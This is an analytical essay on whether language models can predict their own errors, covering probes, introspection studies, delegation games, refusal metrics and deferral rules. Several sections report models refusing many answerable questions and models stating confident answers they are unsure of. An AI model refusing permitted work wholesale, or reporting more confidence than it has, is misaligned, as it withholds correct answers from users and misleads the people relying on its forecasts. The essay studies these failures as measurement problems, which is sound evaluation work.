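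Suppose a model will succeed at 80 of 100 law questions and 20 of 100 statistics questions. In each subject, it forecasts 70% for the 50 questions that look easiest and 30% for the rest. It gets all 50 of the easier-looking law questions right, and its 20 correct statistics answers are all to easier-looking questions. AUROC is 0.81 within each subject, so the model would do well at choosing between two questions from the same subject, which requires only a ranking. But its average forecast is 50% in both subjects, so judging by its forecasts, the model would seem equally good at law and statistics.

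*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to decide, before answering, whether to solve a math problem itself or hand it to a stronger system. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. After one kind of training, the model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself, very close to the share that were solvable, 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% it would have gotten right by keeping every problem. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

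A user who has some sample questions can ask the model to estimate its chance of answering each one correctly, then average the estimates. This gives the model specific questions to attempt. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average confidence over individual rows correlated strongly with its performance on the task, but the correlation was much weaker for the three smaller models. Averaging doesn't remove any general overconfidence, so the average is more reliable for comparing types of task than for predicting a success rate.

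## Self-knowledge or general knowledge of what is hard

A model could forecast many of its failures without knowledge of itself, by recognizing tasks that most models or people fail. Much of the evidence so far fits this explanation, including the effort ratings collected by Bhattacharyya and colleagues and the results of the contract game, which used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed.

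A forecast demonstrates self-knowledge only if it contains information about the particular model that an outsider reading the same task could not supply. Researchers say a system has privileged access when it can use information about its own state that outside observers cannot.

### People predicting themselves and others

In 1986, Nelson and three colleagues compared three predictors of a person's later memory performance: the person's own feeling of knowing, other people's average feeling of knowing, and item difficulty, measured by how many people got each question right. Item difficulty predicted performance best, followed by the person's own feeling and then other people's average feeling. People therefore had some information about their own memory that was not in other people's feelings of knowing.

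*Predicting others' memory performance* (Tullis and Fraundorf, 2017) found that people's judgments about themselves have the same advantage over other people's intuitions. In three experiments, participants judged how well they or someone else would remember word pairs. Their judgments about others were better than chance but less accurate than their judgments about themselves. Tullis and Fraundorf attribute the difference to quirks in how someone processes a pair, which nobody else can observe.

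General and personal knowledge are hard to separate completely, because people learn what is hard partly from their own experience. In *Predicting the memorability of scene pictures*, Navarro-Báez, Undorf and Bröder (2024) asked people how memorable pictures were in general. The ratings became considerably more accurate after participants studied a different set of pictures. A language model's estimate of what is hard for others may likewise depend partly on how easily it can produce the answer itself.

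### Three tests and a worked example

For example, two models, A and B, might each solve 100 of the same 200 tasks. Both solve 80 easy tasks and fail 80 hard ones. Of the remaining 40, A solves 20 and B solves the other 20.

A's forecasts reflect only how hard tasks are in general. It forecasts a 90% chance of success on the easy tasks, 10% on the hard ones, and 50% on the 40 in between, where the models differ. Its AUROC is 0.98 over all 200 tasks but 0.50 on those 40, no better than chance, because it gives them all the same forecast.

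If A has some self-knowledge, it might instead split those 40 tasks into two groups. It forecasts a 60% chance of success for 15 of the 20 tasks it will solve and 5 of the 20 it will fail, and a 40% chance for the other 20.

| A's forecasts reflect | AUROC, all 200 tasks | AUROC, 40 tasks where A and B differ |
|---|---|---|
| General difficulty only | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| General difficulty and some self-knowledge | 0.99 | 0.75 |

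Scoring only the tasks on which similar models differ makes the self-knowledge obvious, while the full set almost hides it.

Another test is to have a second model, B, forecast model A's results. If both models can judge only general difficulty, B's forecasts of A's results will be as good as A's own. The test has to run in both directions, because A might beat B at predicting A's results by being the better forecaster. If so, A should also beat B at predicting B's results.

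Researchers can also control for difficulty with a partial correlation. They estimate how much of the forecasts and the results difficulty can explain, subtract that from each, and correlate what remains. Nothing would remain of A's first set of forecasts, because difficulty explains them completely.

The statistical control depends on a good measure of difficulty. With a crude measure, some of the effect of difficulty remains and looks like self-knowledge. The model's own estimate of what others would find hard can also be used as the measure, but if that estimate partly reflects the model's own chance of success, controlling for it removes some real self-knowledge.

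### Forecasts read from the question alone

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a forecast inside the model before it had written anything. They recorded the internal activity of six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of each question. They then averaged the activity that preceded right answers and the activity that preceded wrong ones. The difference between these averages defines a direction, and a new question's score is how far its activity lies along it:

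Direction = average activity before right answers − average activity before wrong answers

Score = (activity − midpoint of the two averages) · direction ÷ length of the direction

This is a very simple linear probe. The researchers compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier called an "assessor". The probe and the assessor were trained on the same record of right and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. The assessor had no access to the model's activity and received only an embedding of the question (a list of numbers summarizing its meaning) from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

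| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Grade-school math problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the assessor, which used only the text of the question, beat the probe for every model except the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, where the probe scored 0.83 and the assessor 0.76. On the other factual sets the probe usually did better, and Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the model's internal activity contains information about its abilities that the question's meaning does not.

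The comparison doesn't quite establish that. An embedding model is built to represent what a text is about, and it may not represent well how famous a person or city is. Fame affects how hard a question is for models in general, since any model will have read more about a famous person. On the birth-year questions, the highest-scoring correct answers for one Mistral model included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which most models would find easy. A comparison with a probe on the activity of a second language model reading the same question is missing.

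### One model's activity and another model's errors

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would each answer a question correctly. One kind used the model's own activity on the question, and the other used a different model's activity on the same question.

On the full test sets, probes of a model's own activity did not consistently predict its correctness better than probes of another model's activity. The three models' results agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so signs that one model would succeed usually applied to the others too. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On three factual sets, a model's own activity predicted its correctness better than the best outside model's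 activity did, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over the network's layers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it did slightly worse.

Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC rather than in AUROC points. Their published figures imply that probes on a model's own activity scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where the models differ. For Gemma and Qwen, the same probes scored about 0.75 on the full trivia set, so most of their apparent ability to predict correctness depended on questions that the models get right or wrong together. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because questions on which similar models differ are often close calls for both, and more of the results are then due to chance.

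This test also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. Its activity contains signs of its own success, and on these questions it succeeds only when the other model fails. That may be why some of the outside probes scored slightly below chance. The gap is still evidence that a model's activity contains something specific to that model, since otherwise it would not matter whose activity the probe used. But the gap exaggerates how much a model gains from access to its own activity.

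The difference between facts and math is plausible, because which obscure facts a model has stored depends on its training, while the difficulty of a math problem depends largely on the problem itself. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This pattern would fit a signal produced as the model retrieves the fact.

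### Whole models trained to predict each other

A probe can extract only fairly simple patterns. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained entire models to predict correctness instead. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Qwen would answer it correctly and whether Llama would. The table gives the AUROCs.

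| Model whose success is predicted | Qwen predicting | Llama predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy, the share of predictions that were right. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done just as well. AUROC is more informative here, and by that measure Qwen predicts both models' results better than Llama does.

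Averaging the two directions cancels out that general superiority. The average AUROC is 0.755 for models predicting themselves and 0.743 for models predicting each other, an advantage of about 0.01. Two similar comparisons among smaller models give advantages of 0.009 and 0.005. All three are positive, but Qwen2.5-7B's score for predicting itself differed by 0.011 between the two comparisons among smaller models, so gaps of this size could come from variation between training runs. Kadavath and colleagues found similarly small differences in 2022. The scores also cover all questions, including the many on which the models agree, so a modest amount of self-knowledge might not show up in them, as in the 200-task example.

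Xiao and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on the records of eight models at once. Given only the question, its predictions were about two percentage points more accurate than those of models trained on a single model's record. The researchers attribute this to similarities in which questions are hard for different models. The combined model also had eight times as many training examples, which probably helped.

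### Predicting behavior instead of correctness

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict, without written reasoning, properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the reply would favor a short-term option. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

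Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training that included no hypothetical questions, its predictions matched its new behavior more often (35.4%) than its old behavior (21.7%).

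Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would say and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character, which they could hardly work out before writing the first word. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer under pressure from the user. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

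*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for the advantage. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself best without introspecting. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama did.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which of two words better continued a text. They then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and every other model assigned to the same sentences and words. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, they found that a model had no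 advantage in predicting itself. This does not refute Binder and colleagues, who used a different task and trained their models to predict themselves, but their experiment did not control for similarity between models.

Later results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that models without special training predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021), on tasks such as naming a later word of their own reply. This study did not control for similarity either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behavior and about each other's. Each model's behavior was predicted as well by the other model as by itself.

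*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) instead gave models a record of their own measured behavior and asked them to predict how they would behave on new evaluations. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for predictions by an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. As in the 1986 experiment on memory, a record of performance was useful, but its subject had no special advantage in interpreting it.

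In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a stricter standard, under which introspection requires a model to represent its own states as states. They argue that a model can simulate itself without doing this. A simulation that revealed a model's particular weaknesses would still help predict its errors, whether or not it counted as introspection.

Their other requirement does matter for forecasting. A report counts as evidence of privileged access only if nobody could have produced it from the input alone. In one experiment they re-examined, models had to classify how strongly they held a known fact against contradictory evidence in the prompt. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Simple classifiers given only two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50% and 57%.

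Even a perfect self-simulation would not show whether a model's answer is right, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. It could only predict what the model would answer, and perhaps how consistently.

### Answering or passing the question to a teammate

Most of the experiments so far use probes or direct questions. Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* instead uses a method from research on animals, which cannot state their confidence but can decline a trial. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

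The model first sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and a note of whether the teammate got each one right, so it can estimate how good the teammate is. Before the game, it also takes a plain test on all the game's questions. A model that can anticipate its errors should delegate the questions it failed on that test to the teammate. It never has to give a confidence number, so it can't do well just by giving one that sounds reasonable for the question.

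It could still delegate whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore calculated the partial correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier results after removing the influence of these surface cues:

- the subject and human-rated difficulty of the science questions (GPQA)
- the topic and type of answer of the factual questions (SimpleQA)
- the length of the question and its share of characters that are not letters
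- for models that reveal their token probabilities, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right

He tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on both sets of questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Many models had a partial correlation reliably above zero, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest value was only 0.3, and few models were reliably above zero on all four versions.

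A model's result on a single test is a noisy measure of its confidence, so Ackerman also used the spread of its answer probabilities on the multiple-choice versions. The spread predicted the models' decisions better, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. The models therefore seem to use some internal signal of uncertainty, though it often fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

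Surface cues often influenced delegation decisions at least as much as the models' earlier results did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. These models seem to rely on an idea of what should be hard that doesn't match what is hard for them.

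Misleading cues make decisions worse rather than making models falsely appear to know themselves, so removing the cues' influence need not lower the scores. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, gives a maximum correlation of 0.32 without the controls. It covers fewer models and uses a slightly different calculation, but the similar maximum suggests that these particular cues do not explain the best results.

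General difficulty could still account for a good deal of the partial correlations. Question length and topic don't measure how obscure a name is, and the estimate about college-educated people was available for only some of the models. A stronger control would be the share of the other models that got each question right. Ackerman had the results needed to calculate it, because all the models took the same tests, but he didn't include it.

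The game measures self-knowledge better than direct questions do. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their answers tracked the surface cues more closely than their game decisions did, and in most cases tracked their internal uncertainty less closely. He also tried a version without a teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and passing left the score unchanged. Decisions in that version depended more on estimated general difficulty than decisions in the Delegate Game did. Most forecasts in earlier sections are stated probabilities, which may be especially likely to reflect how hard a question looks.

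In the main game, the model writes either an answer or the letter for delegating, so a model with a strong candidate answer might write it without assessing its confidence. Ackerman therefore had some models first choose only whether to answer, then see the question again. In this version, which is the closest to a true prospective judgment, the correlations shrank but generally remained positive.

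The benefit to the team was small. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team outscored the better of its two players working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models had poor thresholds for delegating as well as weak signals. Grok 3 delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tested whether models can anticipate what they would say. The model sees a question it has already answered, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To change its answer reliably, it must work out what it said before. As a baseline, Ackerman measured how often models changed their answers when told only that the response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that random guessing, choosing implausible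 options or added noise could not explain. Success in this game did not correlate with success in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and anticipating whether it will be right may be separate abilities.

### When general difficulty is enough

General knowledge of which tasks are hard may be enough for a user who can check only some of a model's work. In the 200-task example, general difficulty alone identifies 80 of A's 100 failures. The forecasts could also come from a cheaper model, or from a predictor trained on past results, instead of from A. Xiao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on eight models' records, and it judged Llama3-70B's finished answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own confidence.

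Knowing how hard tasks are in general does not help predict errors peculiar to one model. These errors occur on tasks that most models can do, perhaps because this model learned an outdated fact or lost an ability during later training. The tasks look easy, so the forecast chance of success is high and nobody checks the model's answers.

It also fails when the alternative is another model of similar strength. Passing A's 80 hard tasks to B gains nothing, because B fails them too. Any gain has to come from the 40 tasks that only one of the two models solves. If A can judge only general difficulty, it has to choose among these at random, and passing 20 of them to B would on average fix 10 failures and lose 10 successes. With the self-knowledge in the example (an AUROC of 0.75 on those tasks), A would give B 15 tasks that A would fail and 5 that it would solve, raising the total solved from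 100 to 110. With an AUROC of 0.55, near the top of the range for Ashuach and colleagues' probes, the total would rise to about 102.

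## Telling knowledge of errors from general caution

A model can also appear to foresee its failures when it has only become more cautious. Generic hedging means lowering confidence, or refusing more often, on all tasks alike. When an overconfident model hedges this way, its calibration improves but its resolution stays the same, as when all ten forecasts in the earlier example dropped by 42 points.

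### Matching averages on medical questions

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, none newer than 2024, on 655 medical licensing questions, each worded three ways. The models chose an answer and split 100% confidence among the four options in the same reply, so these judgments were retrospective.

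Qwen2-72B got 57.8% of the questions right, and its average confidence was 57.7%. But it was only slightly more confident when it was right (58.6% on average) than when it was wrong (56.5%). If the ratings for right and wrong answers were each roughly bell-shaped, the published averages and spreads imply an AUROC of about 0.53. A doctor could use these ratings to estimate how often Qwen is right, but they would be almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

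Gemini looked much worse, with 86.5% confidence and 59.1% accuracy. Yet the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers was 1.6 points, close to Qwen's 2.1. Subtracting 27 points from all of Gemini's ratings would make its average calibration look about as good as Qwen's, but the ratings would still barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o had the largest gap at 5.4 points, which implies an AUROC of about 0.60.

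A model's overall level of confidence also depends on how it is asked. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 63% in this study, 11 points below its accuracy. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) instead asked for a single number from 0 to 100 after each answer to a US medical licensing question, and GPT-4o consistently gave more than 80.

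GPT-4o got 89% of those questions right, and its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10. Forecasting 89% every time would have scored the same. The probability it assigned to its chosen letter had a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.87, compared with an AUROC of 0.70 for its stated confidence. The letter probability was therefore much better at picking out errors, but its Brier score was only slightly better.

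### A reviewer told to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues analyzed hedging more carefully than most. They repeated their reviews of finished software patches with a bug-finding prompt. In it, they told the reviewing copy of the model to explore the code, look actively for problems such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving an estimate. These reviews took about 23 steps and cost $0.52 each, compared with 13 steps and $0.23 for ordinary ones.

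Calibration improved for all three models. To find out why, the researchers calculated how far confidence fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed. General caution should lower confidence equally on both, while finding real faults should lower it mostly on the patches that failed.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, bug-finding | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, bug-finding |
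|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt produced a plain downward shift. Kaddour and colleagues compared it with Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate forecasts after the fact:

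Recalibrated forecast = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × forecast + b))

Platt scaling fits the numbers a and b to known outcomes. As long as a is positive, the tasks stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-finding prompt achieved 0.30 at more than twice the cost.

The figure of 0.01 is probably too low. The paper mentions no separate tasks for fitting the curve, and a curve tested on the tasks it was fitted to automatically matches their average success rate. When the original forecasts contain little information, a is also close to zero, so every patch gets a forecast near the overall success rate. But this supports the researchers' point. If a formula can nearly eliminate calibration error without using the contents of any patch, a smaller reduction is no evidence that GPT found any bugs.

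For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, as expected if the reviewers were finding real faults. However, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks. An experiment would need very roughly 400 tasks for Gemini and 270 for Claude to have an 80% chance of detecting true differences of the measured size.

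Even if a prompt lowers forecasts significantly more for failures than for successes, it may not have helped the model tell them apart. Suppose it turns every 90% forecast into 85% and every 80% forecast into 40%. If a larger share of failures started at 80%, their average will fall further, although the prompt has added no information and the order of the forecasts is unchanged. The AUROC has to rise as well. It rose for both Gemini and Claude, but again not significantly.

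One failed patch shows what a useful warning looks like. The task was to make a search identifier appear in results from OpenLibrary, an online book catalog. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

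Some of the paper's other evidence for the prompt could come from a general drop in confidence alone. Such a drop would reduce the share of failed patches that got an estimate of 70% or more, which fell from 72% to 45%. Kaddour and colleagues also counted how often all three models made the same prediction, treating estimates above 50% as predictions of success. With forecasts made before the work, the models agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44%, and 38% of those were correct. The researchers think the disagreement reveals genuine uncertainty. But most of the patches failed, so predicting failure more often would make more predictions correct, even if the models picked at random which patches to call failures.

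Even with the bug-finding prompt, all three models had worse Brier scores (0.26 to 0.51) than if they had forecast their own success rate for every task (0.17 to 0.23).

### Refusing at random and refusing likely errors

The number of refusals can be just as misleading. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered all of them, and each refuses 30. One refuses at random, so on average it loses 18 right answers and avoids 12 wrong ones. The other refuses questions it is likely to get wrong, so it loses 5 right answers and avoids 25 wrong ones.

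| | Answers everything | Refuses 30 at random | Refuses 30 likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 42 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 28 | 15 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 60% | 60% | 79% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 48% | 33% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 14 | 40 |

The two models have the same refusal rate, so it doesn't distinguish them. The hallucination rate, a common measure, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it refused. Refusing at random halves this rate. A model that refused 65 questions at random would have a rate of 18%, lower than that of the model that knows which questions to avoid. Accuracy on the answered questions distinguishes the two models here, but only because they would have done equally well without refusing.

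Published results often leave the same ambiguity. In *KGHaluBench*, a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of questions correctly. Llama answered only 30.0% incorrectly, compared with Gemma's 58.7%, because it refused far more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) concludes from the equal share of correct answers that the models know equally much. That holds only if Llama would have got nearly every refused question wrong. If Llama refused at random, it would have got about 56% right had it answered every question. It would then know much more than Gemma but be unable to tell which questions it would get wrong.

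Researchers can settle this by making the model answer the questions it refused. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 models in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. Each model could first answer or refuse. The researchers then repeated the refused questions with a new prompt that removed the option to refuse. This let them count the questions each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly, refused but then got right, and refused but then got wrong.

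From these four counts they estimated the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. They assumed that the model's hidden tendencies to refuse and to err follow a joint bell curve, and found the correlation that best reproduces the counts. In the example above, the index would be 0 for the model that refuses at random and about 0.8 for the other.

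Pan and colleagues gave five open-weight models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The gap in refusal rate between the most and least cautious runs was 98% of the average rate. The same gap in the Refusal Index averaged about 18%, ignoring direction, and was large only for Gemma-3-12B. Cautious prompts therefore mostly made the models refuse more, without making them better at choosing what to refuse.

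The prompts still raised accuracy on the answered questions. When a model with some ability to rank questions by risk becomes more cautious, it first drops the questions it ranks as riskiest, so caution can make that ability more useful without improving it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 similarly earned more in the contract game by declining more contracts.

### Scores that reward guessing and scores that reward caution

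Most tests count only right answers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this partly explains why models state falsehoods so confidently. If a right answer earns one point and both errors and refusals earn nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than a refusal. A model trained or selected on such scores will learn to guess. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors more than refusals and rewarding calibrated uncertainty in training.

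The argument explains why models answer when they should not, but not why they fail to tell good answers from bad ones. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same guess, which has a 30% chance of being right, is worth −0.4 points, so refusing is better. But the model has to know its chance is that low. If it cannot tell such questions from the rest, the new scoring can only make it refuse more or fewer questions overall. Over many rounds, training with the penalty might also improve its ability to tell them apart, as training with calibration rewards did to some extent in the household game.

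Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark on Kalai and colleagues' argument. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The main score is:

Net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A model that is wrong more often than right can raise this score by refusing at random. With 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, it scores −20. If it refuses half the questions at random, it scores −10, and if it refuses them all, 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused everything would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested, although none of those models came close to refusing everything.

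The hallucination rate was even easier to misread. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 81%. Their published scores imply that when they gave a clearly right or wrong answer, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 about 44%. Haiku gave fewer answers, but the ones it gave were no more reliable. On *AA-Omniscience*, a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, the lowest hallucination rate (1%) belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can hardly know many such facts, so it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

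The newest results give better evidence of selective refusal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. These figures imply that Gemini got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable got 22% wrong. Gemini was therefore right on about 93% of the questions it clearly got right or wrong. If it had refused questions at random, it could have answered about 93% of the whole set correctly, which is hard to believe when no model exceeded 68%. It must have refused mainly questions it would have missed, though it may have done so only by recognizing which facts are obscure for any model.

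Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but ranked third or lower on net score. It must have refused or only partly answered at least roughly half of the questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused fewer of the benchmark's public questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 57 on the scale above, about the same as its predecessor's. A score of 57 requires at least 78% of a model's clear answers to be right, but the extra answers must have been right only about half the time, because the score barely changed. If the two models know about the same amount, Mythos 5 had been refusing the questions it was least likely to get right, and Mythos 5.1 was mostly just more willing to answer them.

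The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when uncertain and that its hallucination rate rose to 50%. Anthropic reported that the model gave confident answers surprisingly often when it was uncertain. If these reports are right, some of its errors come from its willingness to answer despite uncertainty, and a better sense of its own limits would not prevent them.

Other benchmarks test whether models refuse questions that nobody should answer. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) lists five kinds from AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta developed: questions with no known answer, questions with a false premise, matters of opinion, questions that lack necessary context, and questions where the user's intention is unclear. A model can recognize all of these from the question or from general knowledge. Refusing them is useful, but it is little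 evidence that the model can tell which ordinary questions it will get wrong.

### How to separate the two

The following steps would show whether a new prompt, model or training method has improved self-knowledge or only increased caution.

1. Include tasks that the model nearly always completes. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used one test of 100 questions that should all be refused, so a program that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Its other test also contained answerable questions. There, an instruction to abstain eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o, but the model also refused 10% of the answerable questions. Easy tasks expose hedging, but they also make it easier to score well on general difficulty alone, so the test still needs tasks on which similar models differ.

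2. Report changes in confidence separately for successes and failures, along with AUROC. A fall in average confidence, or in the number of confident errors, does not distinguish hedging from insight.

3. Recalibrate before comparing. The experimenter fits a curve such as Platt scaling to each method's forecasts on half of the tasks, then compares the methods on the other half. This removes most differences in general confidence, so any remaining advantage in Brier score should come mainly from resolution.

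4. Compare accuracy at equal refusal rates. If one model refuses 10% of questions and another 40%, the experimenter can ask each question many times, rank the questions by how often each model refuses them, and drop the same share for both. Success rates on the dropped questions should come from a second pass in which the models have to answer.

5. Vary the warnings in the prompt. The AA-Omniscience prompt, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues reproduce, says that admitting ignorance is "better" than "get the wrong answer". The forecasting prompt in the Python experiment warned of a costly mistake. Results from a single such prompt mix the model's knowledge with its response to the warning. If the refusal rate changes with the wording but AUROC or the Refusal Index does not, the warning has affected only caution.

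None of these steps requires access to a model's internal activity, but the last two multiply the number of runs. The extra runs take little compute for factual questions but a lot for software repairs.

### When caution is worth having anyway

One could object that the distinction doesn't matter when errors do serious harm. A hospital may prefer a model that refuses too much to one that invents a dosage, whatever the reason for the refusals. A lower confidence estimate can also be less misleading. An engineer who is told that a patch has a 35% chance of working, instead of 73%, will at least know to review it.

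The objection is right about overconfident models, but it supports a cruder policy than it seems to. Suppose a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs three. In the example above, answering all 100 questions scores −60, and refusing 30 at random improves this to −42. But refusing everything scores 0, which is better still. In general, if a model answers a randomly chosen share of N questions, its expected score is:

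Score = share answered × N × [p − λ(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's success rate and λ is the penalty for an error. The best share of questions to attempt is zero if the bracket is negative and 100% if it is positive, so refusing some questions at random is never the best policy. A high penalty can therefore justify keeping a model away from a whole type of work. That decision requires only the model's success rate on that work, and the model need not predict its own errors. At the same penalty, the model that refused its likely errors would score 10, making it the only one of the three worth using.

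Blanket caution also deprives users of right answers. *KGHaluBench* found that GPT-oss-20B refused 56% of the benchmark's questions and that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused about half. Some of those refusals surely prevented errors, but each of the others withheld a right answer. Users who only need less inflated forecasts can get them without losing those answers by recording a model's results for a while and adjusting its forecasts themselves.

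## Deciding when to hand a task over: deferral, escalation and oversight

An engineer who is told that an agent has a 72% chance of fixing her login service still has to decide whether to rely on it. That depends on how much time a review would take and how much damage a bad fix could do. An hour of a colleague's time is worth spending if a faulty login page could reach customers, but it may not be for a script that only she uses.

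### The threshold rule

Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and f the forecast chance of success. Suppose for now that the reviewer finds and repairs every failure. Handing the task over then always costs c. Relying on the model costs L whenever it fails, which averages (1 − f) × L. Handing over is cheaper when c is less than (1 − f) × L, or equivalently:

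Hand over if f < 1 − c ÷ L

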